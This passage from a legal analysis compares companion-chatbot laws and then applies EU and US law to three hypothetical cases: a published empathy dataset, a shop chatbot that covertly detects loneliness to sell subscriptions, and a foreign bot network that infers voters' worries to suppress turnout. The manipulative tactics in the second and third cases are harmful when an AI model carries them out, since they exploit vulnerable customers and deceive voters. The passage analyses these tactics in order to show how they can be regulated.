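| Disclosure | At the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation | Whenever a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human |
| Suicidal users | The operator must have a procedure for referring them to crisis services | The operator must have such a procedure and publish it |
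| Minors | No separate rules | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content |
| Who can enforce it | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | People harmed by a violation, who can claim at least $1,000 each time |

These two laws mainly deal with suicide and with users mistaking a bot for a human. As passed, neither bans a companion bot from making users feel guilty about leaving or restricts what it may infer about them. Both exempt ordinary customer-service bots.

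The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, has broader powers. It can act against deceptive practices, which are claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It can also act against unfair practices if it shows that they cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. These laws are flexible enough to cover a manipulative chatbot, but they apply to commerce, so they usually don't cover a bot that only spreads political opinions.

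California's general privacy law comes closest to addressing trait inference. Its definition of personal information includes inferences about someone's "psychological trends" and "predispositions". Californians can therefore ask a larger company what it has inferred about them, but the law doesn't stop the company from making those inferences.

### Case one: a lab shares an empathy dataset

Suppose a university in the Netherlands publishes 500 conversations about distressing news, with the speakers' personality scores, income and ethnicity but without their names.

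The AI Act hardly matters here, since a dataset isn't an AI system. The GDPR applies if the data is still personal, meaning that somebody could reasonably identify the speakers, and removing names doesn't always prevent that. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that data without names can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on who has the means to identify people. The university probably still has the consent forms, so it would find it hard to argue that the data is anonymous in its own hands.

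The Dutch data protection authority could enforce the rules, and participants could complain to it or sue. The authority would have to establish that the speakers were identifiable. The university would then have to show that it had a legal basis for publishing the data, and an additional legal basis for publishing ethnicity and any remarks about health or religion. The GDPR makes some allowances for research, but it also requires safeguards, and a licence that lets anyone use the data for any purpose would be hard to defend as a safeguard.

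Nobody would have to prove that the data helped a manipulator. But if a scammer did train a bot on the data, this alone wouldn't make the university responsible for the fraud.

An American university that publishes data about Americans is normally outside the GDPR. Its main constraints are the consent form, its ethics board and any agreement with the recipients. For Empathic Conversations, these matter more than any of the laws described here.

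### Case two: a shop's chatbot looks for lonely customers

A German online shop with an annual turnover of €2 million has a chatbot that asks customers friendly questions. When a customer's answers suggest loneliness, the chatbot adopts a warmer tone and recommends a costly subscription. It discloses that it is an AI but not that it estimates customers' moods.

The shop has complied with the disclosure duty. It hasn't broken the ban on inferring emotions, because it uses text and its customers are neither employees nor students. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover loneliness alone. The ban on manipulation could still apply, because this case resembles the hidden inference that the European Commission classes as manipulative. That ban also requires significant harm. A subscription for €15 a month probably doesn't meet that threshold, but talking a pensioner into spending her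 savings would.

Germany's market surveillance authority would supervise the bot, since the shop built it on another company's model. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises a system only if the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. There are exceptions for some sectors. The maximum fine for the shop would be 7% of €2 million, or €140,000.

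Consumer law probably offers a better way to challenge manipulative bots. The European Commission notes that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices doesn't require significant harm. An authority has to show that the practice was likely to make an average consumer, or an average member of a vulnerable group, buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. Knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement also counts against a trader under the directive. In Germany, consumer associations and competitors can take such cases to court.

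The privacy case may be the easiest to prove, because the data protection authority would only need to show that the shop profiled customers without telling them or without a valid legal basis, whether or not anybody bought the subscription.

For the other cases, the best evidence would be the shop's own records. The chatbot's instructions would show whether it was told to look for loneliness. If the shop had tested the warm version on randomly chosen customers, the results would show how many extra subscriptions that version sold. A suspicious customer has none of these records, so the case depends on an authority willing to demand them.

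New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws would probably not apply, because this is a customer-service bot. California's older bot law exempts it because it is disclosed as a bot. The FTC or a state attorney general could call the practice unfair or deceptive, but would have to argue that the hidden profiling mattered to customers' decisions or caused them substantial injury.

### Case three: a covert foreign influence bot

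A company working for a foreign government runs 2,000 fake accounts on a large social network. It uses an open-weight model, infers people's worries from their posts and tries to persuade French and American voters to stay at home on election day.

In the EU, the company breaks the AI Act's duty to disclose its bots. The Act applies to companies abroad when people in the EU receive their systems' output. The Act's ban on manipulation is harder to apply. The fake identities are deceptive, and someone who doesn't vote because of them has made a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, but it is unclear whether a lost vote counts as significant harm. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that can compound them. A false claim that polling stations were under attack would make a stronger case than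 many gloomy posts about politicians.

An authority would also have to connect the accounts to the company and show that the company ran them with AI. Even then, it couldn't easily collect a fine from a firm with no assets in Europe. The EU can impose sanctions instead. Since 2024, its sanctions regime for Russian destabilisation campaigns has let governments freeze assets and ban travel without a criminal trial, though they still need evidence that would stand up in the EU's courts.

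The law is easier to enforce against the social network. Under the DSA, the largest platforms have to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts. The Commission can fine a platform that doesn't. It would have to prove that the platform's precautions were inadequate, but not who ran the bots. EU rules in force since October 2025 also restrict how advertisers target political ads, and bar most sponsors outside the EU from placing them in the three months before a vote. Those rules work best against someone who buys ads, but this company relies on fake accounts.

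US federal law bans foreign nationals from spending money to influence elections, and it generally requires people who do political work in the US for a foreign government to register. Prosecutors have also used the broader charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. To convict, they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who the operators were and that they acted knowingly. California's bot law would also apply if the state could show that the operators wanted to deceive people in California and influence their votes.

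In 2018, American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over the operation that targeted the 2016 election. The individuals were beyond the reach of American courts, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against the one company that had contested them in court.
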